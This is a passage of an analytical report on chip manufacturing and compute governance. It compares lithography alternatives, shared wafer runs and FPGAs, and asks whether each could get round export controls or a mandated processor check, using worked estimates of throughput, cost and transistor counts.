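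NNCI does not ask its sites to report what anyone made. Its common statistics include each user's research field, which users often choose themselves, but not the function of a circuit. It also withholds the names of 139 companies from its published list because of their contracts with individual sites, though the sites presumably know who they are. Some customers pay staff to do the work and never enter the building.

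Each site sets its own access rules, so some may well ask for more detail. Staff have a practical reason to ask about materials and chemicals, since one careless user can contaminate a shared furnace, but no such reason to ask what a circuit computes. They also could not easily work that out by watching someone etch a wafer. A rule could require users to declare any processor they plan to make and submit its design files. Collecting the declarations would be fairly easy because the 71 American facilities already have managers and user records, but checking them would require people who can read a chip layout.

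A circuit that verifies digital signatures, which is only one part of the mandated check, typically needs tens of thousands of transistors, more than RV16X-NANO has in total. Requiring the check in every processor would in effect ban these research chips, so lawmakers would probably exempt chips below a certain number of transistors or a certain speed. At present, such an exemption would leave very little computing power unchecked, though it would still allow simple controllers.

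The student workshops are harder to supervise because anyone can download the Hacker Fab's plans and build the printer at home, leaving no record at a shared facility. For now, the least supervised equipment is also the least capable, and people who can make whole processors do so in laboratories where their colleagues know them. Cheaper tools could change this, especially if the student teams learn to align many layers and raise their yields.

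## Patterning chips without the controlled lithography machines

Governments that want to limit who can make advanced chips usually start with lithography machines, because these determine how fine a fab's patterns can be and very few companies make the best ones. According to *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners, which cost about $225 million each. The newest version costs about $400 million.

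Scanners also need spare parts and service for as long as they run. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous analyst @lithos_graphein (2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Senate that would ban sales of the best DUV scanners to China and stop ASML from servicing those already there. But these controls are much less effective if someone can print fine patterns another way. Four candidates are electron beams, stamps, X-rays and a Japanese line of miniature machines.

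### What limits a scanner

The smallest detail that an optical machine can print in one exposure is

feature size = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is again the wavelength of the light and NA the numerical aperture of the lens. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the design of the mask and the angle of the light. The earlier calculation for Carnegie Mellon's $3,000 stepper used this formula with k₁ = 0.61. Industrial fabs get k₁ down to about 0.3, and it cannot go below 0.25 for a repeating pattern of lines printed in one exposure.

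| Machine | λ | NA | Feature size at k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

An immersion scanner has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a numerical aperture above 1. Even at k₁ = 0.25, the scanner cannot print lines narrower than about 36 nm in one exposure, so a fab without EUV has to split the patterns of its finest layers over several exposures.

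Simple controller chips don't need features this fine. Canon (2020) lists a stepper that uses 365 nm light to print 350 nm lines, about the size Intel used for some Pentium processors in the mid-1990s. It processes at least 105 wafers an hour, each 200 mm across. A newer model reaches 130 (Canon, 2024).

Scanners for larger wafers are faster still. Canon plans to start selling a dry 193 nm scanner in December 2026 that processes up to 235 wafers an hour, according to *Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Canon's new 248 nm scanner processes 400 an hour, according to IT之家's *佳能发布 KrF 半导体光刻机 FPA-6400ES6a，宣称实现高生产率和业界高水平套刻精度*. Both rates are for a single layer.

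### Writing with electrons

An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly from a computer file, without a mask. It focuses electrons to a spot a few nanometres wide and sweeps them across an electron-sensitive resist. The electrons' wavelength is so short that it hardly limits resolution, and laboratory machines from makers such as JEOL and Raith can draw lines about 10 nm wide. These machines typically cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

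The drawback is speed. The resist needs a certain electric charge per unit area, called the dose, and the beam delivers charge at a rate equal to its current. The writing time is therefore

time = dose × area / current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². Suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per cm² and the pattern covers 30% of the wafer. The beam then has to deliver

100 µC/cm² × 0.30 × 707 cm² ≈ 0.021 coulombs.

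At a current of 1 nanoampere (nA), which suits very fine work, this takes 21 million seconds, or about 245 days, for one layer. At 100 nA it takes about two and a half days. Moving and aligning the wafer adds to both times.

Electron-beam writing can be sped up with a stronger beam or a more sensitive resist, but both have limits. Electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam spreads out and draws blurrier lines. A more sensitive resist would need fewer electrons, but random variation in their number would then matter more. At a dose of 100 µC/cm², a square 10 nm wide receives about 620 electrons, give or take 4%. At a tenth of that dose it would receive about 62, give or take 13%, and on a chip with billions of such squares, many would get too few electrons to print properly.

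The remaining option is to use many beams at once. To match Canon's 235 wafers an hour, a machine would have to deliver the 0.021 coulombs in 15 seconds, which takes about 14,000 beams of 100 nA each. All of them must stay in focus and in position, and a single stuck beam can leave a flaw in many dies. The machine would also have to handle about 46 trillion bits a second if it divided the wafer into 10 nm squares and switched a beam on or off for each. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a machine with thousands of beams and went bankrupt in 2018.

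The Californian company Multibeam has a more modest aim. Its machines use an array of small electron columns to write on different parts of the wafer at the same time. The company claims more than 100 times the throughput of conventional electron-beam machines, according to eeNews Europe's *Multibeam brings back e-beam lithography, SkyWater buys in*. With a 100-fold speedup, the 100 nA example would take about 35 minutes per layer, still about 140 times as long as the scanner takes.

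Multibeam's first tool took 200 mm wafers and had a resolution of 80 nm (Lapedus, *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*). The new model, the MBX, also takes 300 mm wafers. The American chipmaker SkyWater got its system through a $38 million defence contract, according to *Skywater fab adopts e-beam lithography* (2020). That sum presumably also paid for development, so it is only a rough guide to the price. The Pentagon wanted many different designs in small numbers, a market that makers of optical scanners have little interest in. Multibeam (2026) has since announced an order, for delivery in 2027, from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, which mainly wants to print the connections between chips.

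Electron beams look much better to someone who needs only a few chips. Writing a 0.1 cm² controller takes 50 minutes per layer at a beam current of 1 nA, and 30 seconds at 100 nA. Even at 1 nA, the beam could write 40 layers in under a day and a half. That is fast enough for Fab2 to build its prototyping fabs around an electron beam, and the beam's speed would not stop a user of a shared university cleanroom from making one controller.

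A large AI processor with an 8 cm² die takes 40 minutes per layer at a beam current of 100 nA. At that rate, one machine would need about 30 years to pattern 10,000 such dies with 40 layers each, even if every die worked and the finest layers did not need a weaker beam.

### Stamping the pattern

Writing every chip with an electron beam is slow, so nanoimprint lithography uses the beam to make a stamp and then prints the stamp's pattern many times. The machine puts liquid resist on the wafer, presses the stamp into it and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. The resolution depends on how fine the stamp's features are, because no lens forms the pattern.

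Canon sells the best-known nanoimprint machine. It prints 14 nm lines on 300 mm wafers, which Canon considers sufficient for the 5 nm node, according to the product page *FPA-1200NZ2C*. Each imprint covers 26 by 33 mm. In the earlier example, a 1 nA beam would need about three days to write a pattern of that size, compared with 245 days for a whole wafer. The machine could then copy the pattern across many wafers.

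Canon has hinted at a price of about $15 million for its nanoimprint machine, a tenth of what an EUV scanner cost at the time, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Canon entra nella produzione dei chip, si parte dai 5 nanometri*. Canon gave no throughput at the 2023 launch, but one of its papers had reported 90 wafers an hour three years earlier, according to *Canon announces alternative to EUV litho for writing 5nm circuitry* (2023). If that figure holds in production, nanoimprint is the only one of the four methods with a known speed anywhere near a scanner's.

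The stamp touches the wafer, so a speck of dust can spoil the imprint and damage the stamp, which may then print the same flaw on every later die. In 2015 and 2016, Canon's pilot machine left about one defect per square centimetre, and a stamp lasted for fewer than 100 wafers, according to PatSnap, a patent-search company. If ten layers of a chip had that many defects and every defect was fatal, a 0.1 cm² controller would have a yield of exp(−1), or 37%, while an 8 cm² processor would have a yield of exp(−80), or effectively zero. Canon has worked on the problem for a decade since, but it has not published a defect rate for the current machine.

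The known users of Canon's machines also suggest a limited role for them. Ferra.ru's *Canon начнет выпуск установок для нанопечатной литографии уже в этом году* reports that the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia have tested the machines and that flash memory is a particularly suitable product. Flash can tolerate some defects because manufacturers include spare cells and error correction. Canon also shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a semiconductor consortium, in September 2024 (Canon, 2024). The company told reporters that it does not expect to displace EUV.

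Other companies are developing the technique too. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, showed stamps with 10 nm lines in December 2025 and plans mass production in 2027, according to MForum.ru (2026), a Russian trade site. The Chinese company Prinano has a machine similar to Canon's and has used it for optical chips on 200 mm wafers. Prinano has published no yield, defect density or customer list, and no outsider has confirmed its results. A Chinese machine matters more for export controls than a Japanese one, because Canon may need a licence from the Japanese government to export.

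### X-rays and Substrate

X-ray lithography uses light with a shorter wavelength than EUV. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with it in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. The industry lost interest because lithography with ordinary light kept improving. Bright X-rays also required a large particle accelerator, and almost no material bends or reflects them.

The American start-up Substrate revived the idea in October 2025, when it announced $100 million in funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Its machine accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between alternating magnets, which make them give off X-rays, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Substrate*. The company claims the machine can print 12 nm features, and contact holes with centres 30 nm apart. According to TrendForce (2025), it also claims it will cut the cost of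 an advanced wafer from about $100,000 to $10,000 by the end of the decade. Substrate wants to use the machine in its own US fabs rather than sell it, and to start large-scale production by 2028.

Patel and colleagues examined Substrate's claims. The published lines are 12 nm wide with 24 nm gaps, so the pattern repeats every 36 nm, while the most advanced chips will need repeats of about 20 to 22 nm. Substrate says line widths vary by only 0.25 nm across a wafer, which is finer than fabs can normally measure. Even with favourable assumptions, a cost model for a 5 nm-class process showed savings of 25%. Substrate had claimed 50% for this comparison and promises 90% by 2030.

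X-ray lithography is also physically difficult. At a wavelength of 6.5 nm, each photon carries about 190 electronvolts, compared with 92 for EUV, so the same dose contains about half as many photons. This raises the random variation by about 40%. Each photon also knocks electrons loose, which travel through the resist and blur the pattern. X-rays that pass through the resist can damage the transistors underneath.

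Patel and colleagues are still fairly optimistic. They report that outside contacts consider the machine genuine and that Substrate has exposed wafers at American national laboratories. They put the machine's cost at about $40 million. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, but they say the analysts who wrote the technical part had no access to confidential information. In *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, Hutcheson (2025) scorned the "jaw-dropping coverage" of a little-known company with nothing for sale. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators* says that the images, if they are laboratory results and not simulations, are better than what ordinary EUV scanners print in one exposure.

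No independent measurements or working chips appear to have come out since. Sharp images of lines and holes are good evidence that Substrate can focus X-rays, but weak evidence about speed, yield or cost. Patel and colleagues think volume production could come at the end of the decade in the best case.

### A whole factory of small machines

Minimal Fab shrinks the entire production line. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a government laboratory, developed it with industrial partners for products that sell in small numbers. The wafers are 12.5 mm across, about the size of a shirt button. Each machine performs one kind of step and is 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016).

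The line needs no cleanroom because the wafer travels between machines in a sealed capsule, so only the insides of the capsule and the machines must be clean. It prints patterns with a mirror projector like the one in the Carnegie Mellon stepper, so its resolution is probably around a micrometre, far coarser than that of the other three methods. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial equipment, helps customers plan, build and run such a fab. Its *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* puts the initial investment at "a few hundred million to several billion yen," or very roughly $2 million to several tens of millions.

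The line has produced more complex circuits than Zeloof did. Japan's space agency, JAXA, reported a chip with about 1,000 transistors in *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019). The chip had two levels of aluminium wiring and both kinds of transistor needed for CMOS. Its circuit was a four-bit shift register, which stores four binary digits and moves them along one place at a time. A JAXA circuit designer operated the machines, and the agency says the automated process requires no special skills. Yokogawa repeated the work in its own laboratory in 2021 and found that all the transistors worked after packaging.

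This is still less than half the transistor count of an Intel 4004, and neither organisation has published a yield. The line may also depend on conventional fabs. Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal Fab Technology*, a consultancy's profile, says some users send wafers to them for deposition because the small deposition machines are less developed than the line's other machines.

According to AIST's *Minimal Fab*, each machine takes one minute per wafer. The Russian journal Nanoindustry gives an output of about 10,000 wafers a week, which is one wafer a minute without any stops. A 300 mm wafer has 576 times the area of one of these small wafers, so 10,000 small wafers have the same total area as about 17 large ones. Canon's scanner prints a layer on that many large wafers in less than five minutes.

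### Comparing the speeds

The throughputs below are for one layer, converted to 300 mm wafers. The electron-beam figures come from the worked example and would change with the resist and the pattern.

| Method | Finest detail | Wafers per hour | Price | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon's 193 nm scanner | about 60 nm | up to 235 | not published | Canon |
| Single electron beam | about 10 nm | 0.0002 to 0.02 | up to several million dollars | JEOL, Raith |
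| Many electron columns | 80 nm (first model) | about 1.7, from the maker's claim | $38 million contract | Multibeam |
| Nanoimprint | 14 nm | 90, from an older Canon paper | about $15 million | Canon |
| X-ray | 12 nm (claimed) | not published | about $40 million (estimate) | not for sale |
| Minimal Fab | about 1,000 nm | 0.1 | roughly $2 million and up, for a whole line | Yokogawa |

### From a fine line to a working chip

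As well as drawing fine lines, a patterning machine must place each layer accurately over the one below, and engineers call this accuracy overlay. Patel and colleagues suggest that the error should be no more than about a tenth of the feature size. Canon's old 365 nm stepper roughly meets this standard, with an overlay error of 40 nm for 350 nm lines. Canon's nanoimprint machine can draw the 14 nm lines of a 5 nm-class chip, but its specified overlay of 4 nm or better is almost 30% of that line width. That overlay would suit features of about 40 nm and is too loose to stack the chip's most critical layers.

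Substrate comes closer, claiming an overlay error of 1.6 nm for 12 nm features. ASML achieves about 0.9 nm, even when different machines print successive layers. A large fab needs this accuracy across machines because it cannot hold each wafer until the machine that printed its previous layer is free.

Overlay depends only partly on the printer. Heating a wafer stretches and warps it unevenly, so a pattern that lined up before a furnace step may not line up afterwards. Nikon (2025) has developed a separate measuring machine, the Litho Booster 1000, that measures each wafer before exposure and sends corrections to the scanner.

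A better lithography machine does not solve the problems of etching and deposition. The reactive gases used in etching can make a slightly rough edge rougher. In modern transistors, they also have to cut trenches about ten times as deep as they are wide, and the etching may stop early or the walls may bow. Other steps must remove one material without damaging the material next to it. Deposition then has to lay down films only a few atoms thick, evenly over the whole wafer.

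### Could any of them weaken the controls?

If a $15 million nanoimprint machine could replace a $225 million scanner, many more companies and governments could afford advanced lithography. Nanoimprint and electron-beam machines also avoid the lenses and light sources that have long kept competitors out of the market. Substrate says it built its prototype in a few years, and Patel and colleagues report that several Chinese teams are working on X-ray and accelerator-based methods with state support. Controls that rely on ASML's lead could therefore fail even if nobody copies an ASML machine.

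Nobody has yet made an advanced processor using the alternatives to the controlled lithography machines, despite strong reasons to try. China has had the most to gain from them, but it has got further by using several exposures per layer on DUV scanners and by building a prototype of its own EUV machine. The alternative tools that can print fine features reasonably fast also come from a handful of companies, whose exports governments can license as they do ASML's. The founder of InchFab, an American start-up that sells small fabs, told TechRadar in *Just imagine what could get done* that lithography is still his company's main limitation.

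The immaturity of nanoimprint and X-ray lithography is a convincing reason to doubt that anyone could make AI processors without EUV over the next few years. It is less convincing for the 2030s, when either technique may have matured. The argument does not apply to simple chips such as controllers, because a slow electron beam or a decades-old stepper prints finely enough for someone who wants only a few.

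## Custom chips ordered through open design kits and shared wafer runs

People can get a custom chip without owning any of the equipment described so far. They design the circuit with free software, pay for space on a shared wafer and receive finished chips several months later. A commercial fab does the printing, etching and doping, so the buyer avoids the alignment and yield problems that limit Zeloof and the student fabs.

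The designer starts with a process design kit (PDK), a set of files describing one manufacturing process. It gives the narrowest wire the fab can print, the smallest gap between two wires and the electrical behaviour of the transistors, and usually includes a library of ready-drawn logic gates. Foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies, normally release their kits only under a confidentiality agreement, but anyone can download an open PDK.

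The designer then describes the circuit in a language such as Verilog. One program translates the description into gates from the library, and another places the gates and draws the wires between them. The resulting layout file contains every shape on every layer of the chip. In a shared production run, called a multi-project wafer shuttle, the operator combines many customers' layouts on one set of masks so that the customers share the cost of the masks.

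### The open kits

Google and the American foundry SkyWater published an open design kit for a 130 nm process in 2020. According to Hackaday (2020), the first free run had room for 40 designs, and applicants had to make their designs public. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists three more open kits for processes that fabs run: GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, the 130 nm process of the German research institute IHP, and a 55 nm process from the Chinese company ICsprout.

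ICsprout released its open 55 nm design kit in October 2025 and described it as the most advanced open process at the time. The government of Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University founded the company, according to F-Si (2025), a foundation that promotes free chip-design software. Open kits cannot be used to make a modern AI processor, because no advanced foundry has opened its kit and 55 nm is roughly what the industry used for its best processors in 2006.

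Free design software has also become good enough for whole processors. Researchers at ETH Zurich nearly finished the layout of Iguana, their first chip with IHP's kit, using free tools, but a last-minute problem forced them to submit a backup made with commercial ones (*Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, 2026). *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a later 64-bit processor that can run Linux and was designed entirely with free tools. The chip has the equivalent of 2.7 million simple gates on 34 mm². Commercial tools still give better results, but a government could not stop such a project by restricting licences for them.

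### Tiny Tapeout

The cheapest way to order a custom chip is Tiny Tapeout, a service that divides one slot on a shuttle among hundreds of customers. Its standard tile measures about 160 by 100 µm and holds about 1,000 logic gates, according to Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ*. A simple gate has four transistors, so a tile holds roughly 4,000, compared with 2,300 in an Intel 4004.

Each customer gets a circuit board with one chip that contains everybody's designs, and chooses which design to use. A chip from 2024 includes copies of the Intel 4004 and 8080 and a processor that boots a small version of Linux, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TT06 Development Kit*, and its board costs €250. At his published yields, Zeloof would have almost no chance of making a single working 4004.

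Prices vary between runs. Tiny Tapeout (2025) charged €50 per tile, €100 for the board and €25 for shipping for a run that closed in September 2025. A workshop at JKU, a university in Linz, Austria, costs €195 including a tile, and the board costs another €300.

The seven runs that Tiny Tapeout marks as shipped took between seven and a half and fifteen months to deliver, counting from the closing date. None of the later runs is marked as shipped, including four whose estimated delivery dates have passed, but the list may be out of date. Demand is strong despite the long wait, with 1,395 designs in the seven ordinary runs that closed between March and September 2026.

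Someone who wants an unregulated controller would gain little from a single tile. The microcontroller that comes on the board, a small ready-made computer that operates the custom chip, is far more capable than anything that fits in the tile's 1,000 gates.

### The closure of Efabless

Tiny Tapeout used to buy its slots from Efabless, a Californian company that organised shuttles at SkyWater. Efabless shut down in early 2025 after a funding round failed. When it closed, one batch of Tiny Tapeout chips was waiting for packaging and another was still in SkyWater's fab, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down*. The first batch shipped in December 2025. The second, with 369 designs, will probably never be finished, and Tiny Tapeout cancelled a third.

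Several organisations have since filled the gap:

- ChipFoundry, which two people from Efabless started, runs shuttles at SkyWater. It has bought Efabless's patents and technology (ChipFoundry (2025)), and a run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half the slots.
- wafer.space, founded by the former Google engineer Tim Ansell, sells slots on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process.
- Cadence, the design-software company, offers SkyWater runs with 40 unpackaged chips per slot.
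- IHP runs its own shuttles. German taxpayers paid for the ones Tiny Tapeout first used, so customers could only borrow the chips, for up to two years, and only in the EU and Switzerland.

Tiny Tapeout had no regular SkyWater run between November 2024 and September 2025, even though the open design kit stayed online. To get a chip made from an open kit, a designer also needs a fab that runs the process and a company that collects the orders. Only a handful of companies do either, which would make a rule on shared wafer runs easier to enforce.

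SkyWater's new owner could also close this route. IonQ, a maker of quantum computers, completed its $1.8 billion purchase of the foundry on 31 July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). James (2026) explains in *Semiconductor Fabs Announce New Plans to Rebalance Capacity and Control* that IonQ wants to make its own hardware without waiting for an outside foundry. However, IonQ has promised that SkyWater will keep serving other customers.

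So far, little seems to have changed. SkyWater's kit was still online on 1 September, according to the references in *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* (2026). Tiny Tapeout opened another SkyWater run three weeks later and plans three more for 2027. If IonQ needs the capacity for itself, though, it could easily cut hobbyists' slots. It could not recall the published files, but these describe SkyWater's process and would need changes to work at another fab.

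### What one slot buys

A full slot from wafer.space costs $7,000 to $8,000 and buys 1,000 chips of 20.1 mm² each. The standard ring of contacts around the edge of each chip leaves 12.9 mm² for the circuit. In 2021, Efabless charged $9,750 for 100 packaged chips, according to Business Wire.

Tiny Tapeout's 130 nm tile gives a rough idea of how much fits in that area:

1,000 gates / 0.016 mm² ≈ 62,500 gates per mm²

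Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* expects about half this density at 180 nm, or 31,250 gates per mm². One chip then holds

31,250 × 12.9 ≈ 400,000 gates, or about 1.6 million transistors.

That is about 700 times as many as the 4004 has, and slightly more than Intel's 486 of 1989. The estimate is probably low, because Basilisk fits about 79,000 gates into each square millimetre at 130 nm. Even so, all 1,000 chips together have only a tenth as many transistors as the Apple phone processor mentioned earlier.

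At one fatal defect per square centimetre, the density assumed in the first section, about 82% of the chips should work (a yield of exp(−0.2)). A commercial fab running an old process should do better.

Customers have already made processors this way. One chip from wafer.space's first run, KianV, is a 32-bit processor that can run Linux. Another, Racquet, holds up to 23 very small processors. The second run includes SlugTPU, a neural network accelerator with only 2 KiB of data memory. KianV would make a capable controller, but all three chips are far too limited to run a large language model.

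Buyers do not have to design a processor from scratch, because 29 designs from the first run are public and wafer.space invites customers to build on them. That run closed at the end of November 2025, and wafer.space was sorting the finished chips by the following April, according to wafer.space (2025).

| Order | Process | Price | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Tapeout, one tile and board (2025) | 130 nm | €150 | 1 | €150 |
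| wafer.space, quarter slot (4.9 mm²) | 180 nm | $2,000–3,000 | 1,000 | $2–3 |
| wafer.space, full slot (20.1 mm²) | 180 nm | $7,000–8,000 | 1,000 | $7–8 |
| IHP, 20 mm² | 130 nm | €20,000–30,000 | 20 | €1,000–1,500 |

The last row uses the €1,000 to €1,500 per mm² that IHP quoted for a run planned for late 2025. An individual with some savings and a few months to spare could therefore have a chip made on a shuttle. An organisation can also sign a confidentiality agreement and order from foundries whose kits are not open. Europractice, a European shuttle broker, lists a 45 nm process from GlobalFoundries at €9,350 per mm².

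### Could a rule bind the foundry?

These chips are unregulated only because no law mandates the check. Both wafer.space and IHP let customers keep their designs from the public, but the foundry needs the complete layout to make the masks. A government could therefore require foundries or shuttle operators to refuse any processor without the check. It would not have to search for hidden laboratories, as it would with garage fabs.

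Shuttle operators already automatically reject layouts with wires that are too thin or too close together, but these checks do not cover what the circuit is for. Some operators go further, such as an American shuttle for 28 nm chips that accepts only US entities, forbids sending the chips abroad and has staff review every proposal, according to NW-AI Hub (2026). That shuttle takes only about 20 to 25 projects per run. If a reviewer spent one working day on each design, Tiny Tapeout's recent runs alone would keep about a dozen people busy, so an automatic filter would have to clear most of the designs.

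Software can reconstruct a circuit from its layout, and designers already use such software to check their own work. A screener could count the transistors, measure the memory and recognise regular structures such as large arrays of multipliers. Limits on size or memory would therefore be fairly easy to enforce. If the law also prescribed a fixed layout for the mandated check, software could search for that exact pattern.

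After finding the pattern, the screener would also have to establish that the check controls the processor, so that no program can run unless it passes the check. This is hard to work out from hundreds of thousands of gates, but the foundry could require the customer to supply a proof with every layout, as Tegmark and Omohundro would for programs.

If verifying signatures takes tens of thousands of transistors, the check would use a few per cent of a full wafer.space chip but would not fit in a Tiny Tapeout tile. Lawmakers could exempt tiles or require one check for the whole chip.

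A chip's layout does not show what program the owner will load, so a processor for a washing machine can look exactly like one for a DNA synthesiser. The layout also does not show settings made after production. For example, the first wafer.space run included a small FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after buying it. Its layout contains no processor, but the owner can configure it as a very small one.

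In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of detecting tampering between a chip's design and its manufacture. They found no single technique that protects well enough. They propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets, and they recommend stricter verification for more critical chips. This graduated approach would also suit a mandated check, with automatic limits for small chips and a full review of large ones.

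### A processor on another company's chip

Reviewers would have to examine everything on a chip, because it can contain processors from more than one designer. In bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang explains how he added a processor he chose to a 22 nm security chip that the company Crossbar was developing. Crossbar wanted his advice on making the design more open. He agreed to help on condition that he could use some empty space on the chip and sell a version under his brand.

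The main processor takes up only a couple of per cent of the chip. Memory and the circuits that communicate with other devices take up much more, and Huang's processor shares them with Crossbar's, which uses an ARM design. The same silicon becomes a different product depending on which processor is switched off. Huang's version, the Baochip-1x, runs at 350 MHz and has 4 MiB of permanent memory, so it is much more capable than any chip from an open kit. TSMC makes it in Taiwan with a dedicated set of masks, and Huang believes the supply chain could deliver millions of chips.

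Crossbar knew about the added processor and Huang published most of the design, so the case is not evidence that anyone could add a processor without the foundry noticing. But a reviewer who found the mandated check on Crossbar's processor would still have to look for it on Huang's processor and on the four small processors that handle input and output. Some blocks on the chip remain confidential, and Huang concedes that he cannot rule out back doors in them.

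### Foundries outside the rule

The four open kits are for processes run in the United States, Singapore, Germany and China. The United States might have leverage over the Singapore plant through GlobalFoundries, which has its headquarters in New York State, but it has no such leverage over ICsprout in China. If China did not adopt the rule, anyone allowed to order from ICsprout could get 55 nm chips without the check. The expected price in 2025 was $1,400 to $5,600 per mm², or $28,000 to $112,000 for a 20 mm² design.

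Other countries could ban imports of such chips, but the ban would be hard to enforce. A thousand full-size wafer.space chips cover about 200 cm², a third of a sheet of A4 paper, and a customs officer cannot see whether a bare chip contains the check. Shipping terms like those of the German-funded runs would help only if the foundry was willing to apply them.

If a country with an advanced foundry also refused the rule, its customers could order AI processors without the check as well as controllers.

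## Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) in place of custom ones

The owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can load a processor design onto it in seconds and change the design the next day, without sending a layout to a foundry. Commercial FPGAs are much larger than the one from wafer.space's first run, and some can run language models.

### How an FPGA works

Most of an FPGA is many copies of one small block. Each block has a lookup table, a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs stores four bits. If they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the table acts as an AND gate. Changing the bits to 0, 1, 1 and 1 makes it an OR gate. A table with K inputs stores 2ᴷ bits and can replace any logic circuit with K inputs and one output. Many modern FPGAs use six-input tables, which store 64 bits each.

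Each block also has flip-flops, which hold a bit from one tick of the clock to the next. A processor uses the tables to calculate results and the flip-flops to store them. A fixed grid of wires runs between the blocks, and programmable switches determine which blocks connect. Larger FPGAs also include ready-made multipliers and memories, known as hard blocks, because building them from tables would take up too much space.

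Memory cells across the chip hold the contents of the tables and the settings of the switches. In the most common type of FPGA, these cells lose their contents when the power goes off, so the chip reloads them from a configuration file, or bitstream, each time it starts. The designer describes the circuit in the same way as for a custom chip, but the design software translates the description into tables instead of gates, assigns each table to a block and chooses the wires.

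Many FPGAs leave the factory with no processor for a reviewer to inspect. A company that publishes a processor design could include the mandated check in it, but the owner of an FPGA could delete the check before compiling the design, or load a different processor.

### Precursor, a computer with a replaceable processor

Andrew "bunnie" Huang designed Precursor, a handheld computer built around an FPGA. It stores passwords and can run other security software. It is 7.2 mm thick and has a keyboard, a black-and-white screen, Wi-Fi and 16 MiB of working memory, according to Sutajio Kosagi's product page, *Precursor*. Its processor runs at 100 MHz in a Xilinx Spartan-7 FPGA, the XC7S50. The device cost $512 at launch in 2020 and now costs $590. Huang later put his own processor on Crossbar's security chip.

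Huang, writing as bunnie (2020) in *Introducing*, argued that people trust their computers mostly because they have no choice. Few could check a chip with billions of transistors for hidden circuits. The owner of a Precursor device can read the processor's source code, compile it and load the result onto the FPGA. According to Crowd Supply's *A Guided Tour of the Precursor System on Chip*, the processor is a single core of the open RISC-V design, and the developers expect to keep changing it. In the abstract of his talk *Precursor*, Huang explains that an FPGA "delays the binding of the CPU core to the hardware."

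The owner still has to trust the FPGA itself. A dishonest manufacturer could hide a circuit in it, but would have to guess which lookup tables will later hold the secret keys, and the owner can move the keys by recompiling the processor. The same control over the design lets the owner leave out a checking circuit that a regulator requires.

Precursor gives up speed for this freedom. Huang compares its computing power to a Nintendo DS, a games console from 2004. For comparison, Sutajio Kosagi also lists a Samsung phone from 2020 that cost $138 and had eight cores running at 1.8 GHz. Precursor cost almost four times as much, and its single core runs at an eighteenth of the clock speed. Some of the price difference comes from the small production run, since the company planned to make fewer than 500 devices.

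Precursor would still make a capable controller. Its clock runs 100,000 times as fast as the one in Fudan University's experimental processor, and it has eight general-purpose pins for connecting other electronics. But a language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB even at four bits per parameter, roughly 240 times Precursor's working memory.

A larger FPGA can hold a more powerful computer. *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (Somlo, 2019) describes a machine that runs Linux and the free software needed to compile its own processor, so its owner can modify the processor without a commercial design program or a second computer.

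### The cost of flexibility

An FPGA needs far more silicon than a custom chip (an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC) for the same circuit, because it must include the memory cells, the switches and many wires that a particular design never uses. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) quantified this difference by implementing a set of benchmark circuits on an Altera FPGA and as custom layouts, both in 90 nm processes.

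Circuits that used only tables and flip-flops took up 35 times as much area on the FPGA, on average. They were also three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much dynamic power, which is the power that a circuit consumes when its signals change. If someone filled a given area with copies of one circuit, the FPGA would therefore do about

35 × 3 to 35 × 4 = 105 to 140

times less work per second. Hard blocks reduced the area gap to 18 for the benchmarks, and Kuon and Rose estimated that heavy use of them could bring it below five.

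Features that are √35, or about 5.9, times as wide take up 35 times the area. If the gap is still the same, the 28 nm FPGA in Precursor packs its logic about as densely as a custom chip made at

28 × 5.9 ≈ 165 nm.

An FPGA can provide roughly the same logic density as a chip made in a shared wafer run on the 130 nm and 180 nm processes used with open design kits, and the buyer avoids the wait of several months.

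Newer studies also find a considerable gap between FPGAs and custom chips. *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz, 2018) found that circuits for running image-recognition networks take up about nine times as much area on an FPGA as on a custom chip. These circuits suit FPGAs fairly well because they rely on multipliers and memory, which FPGAs include as hard blocks.

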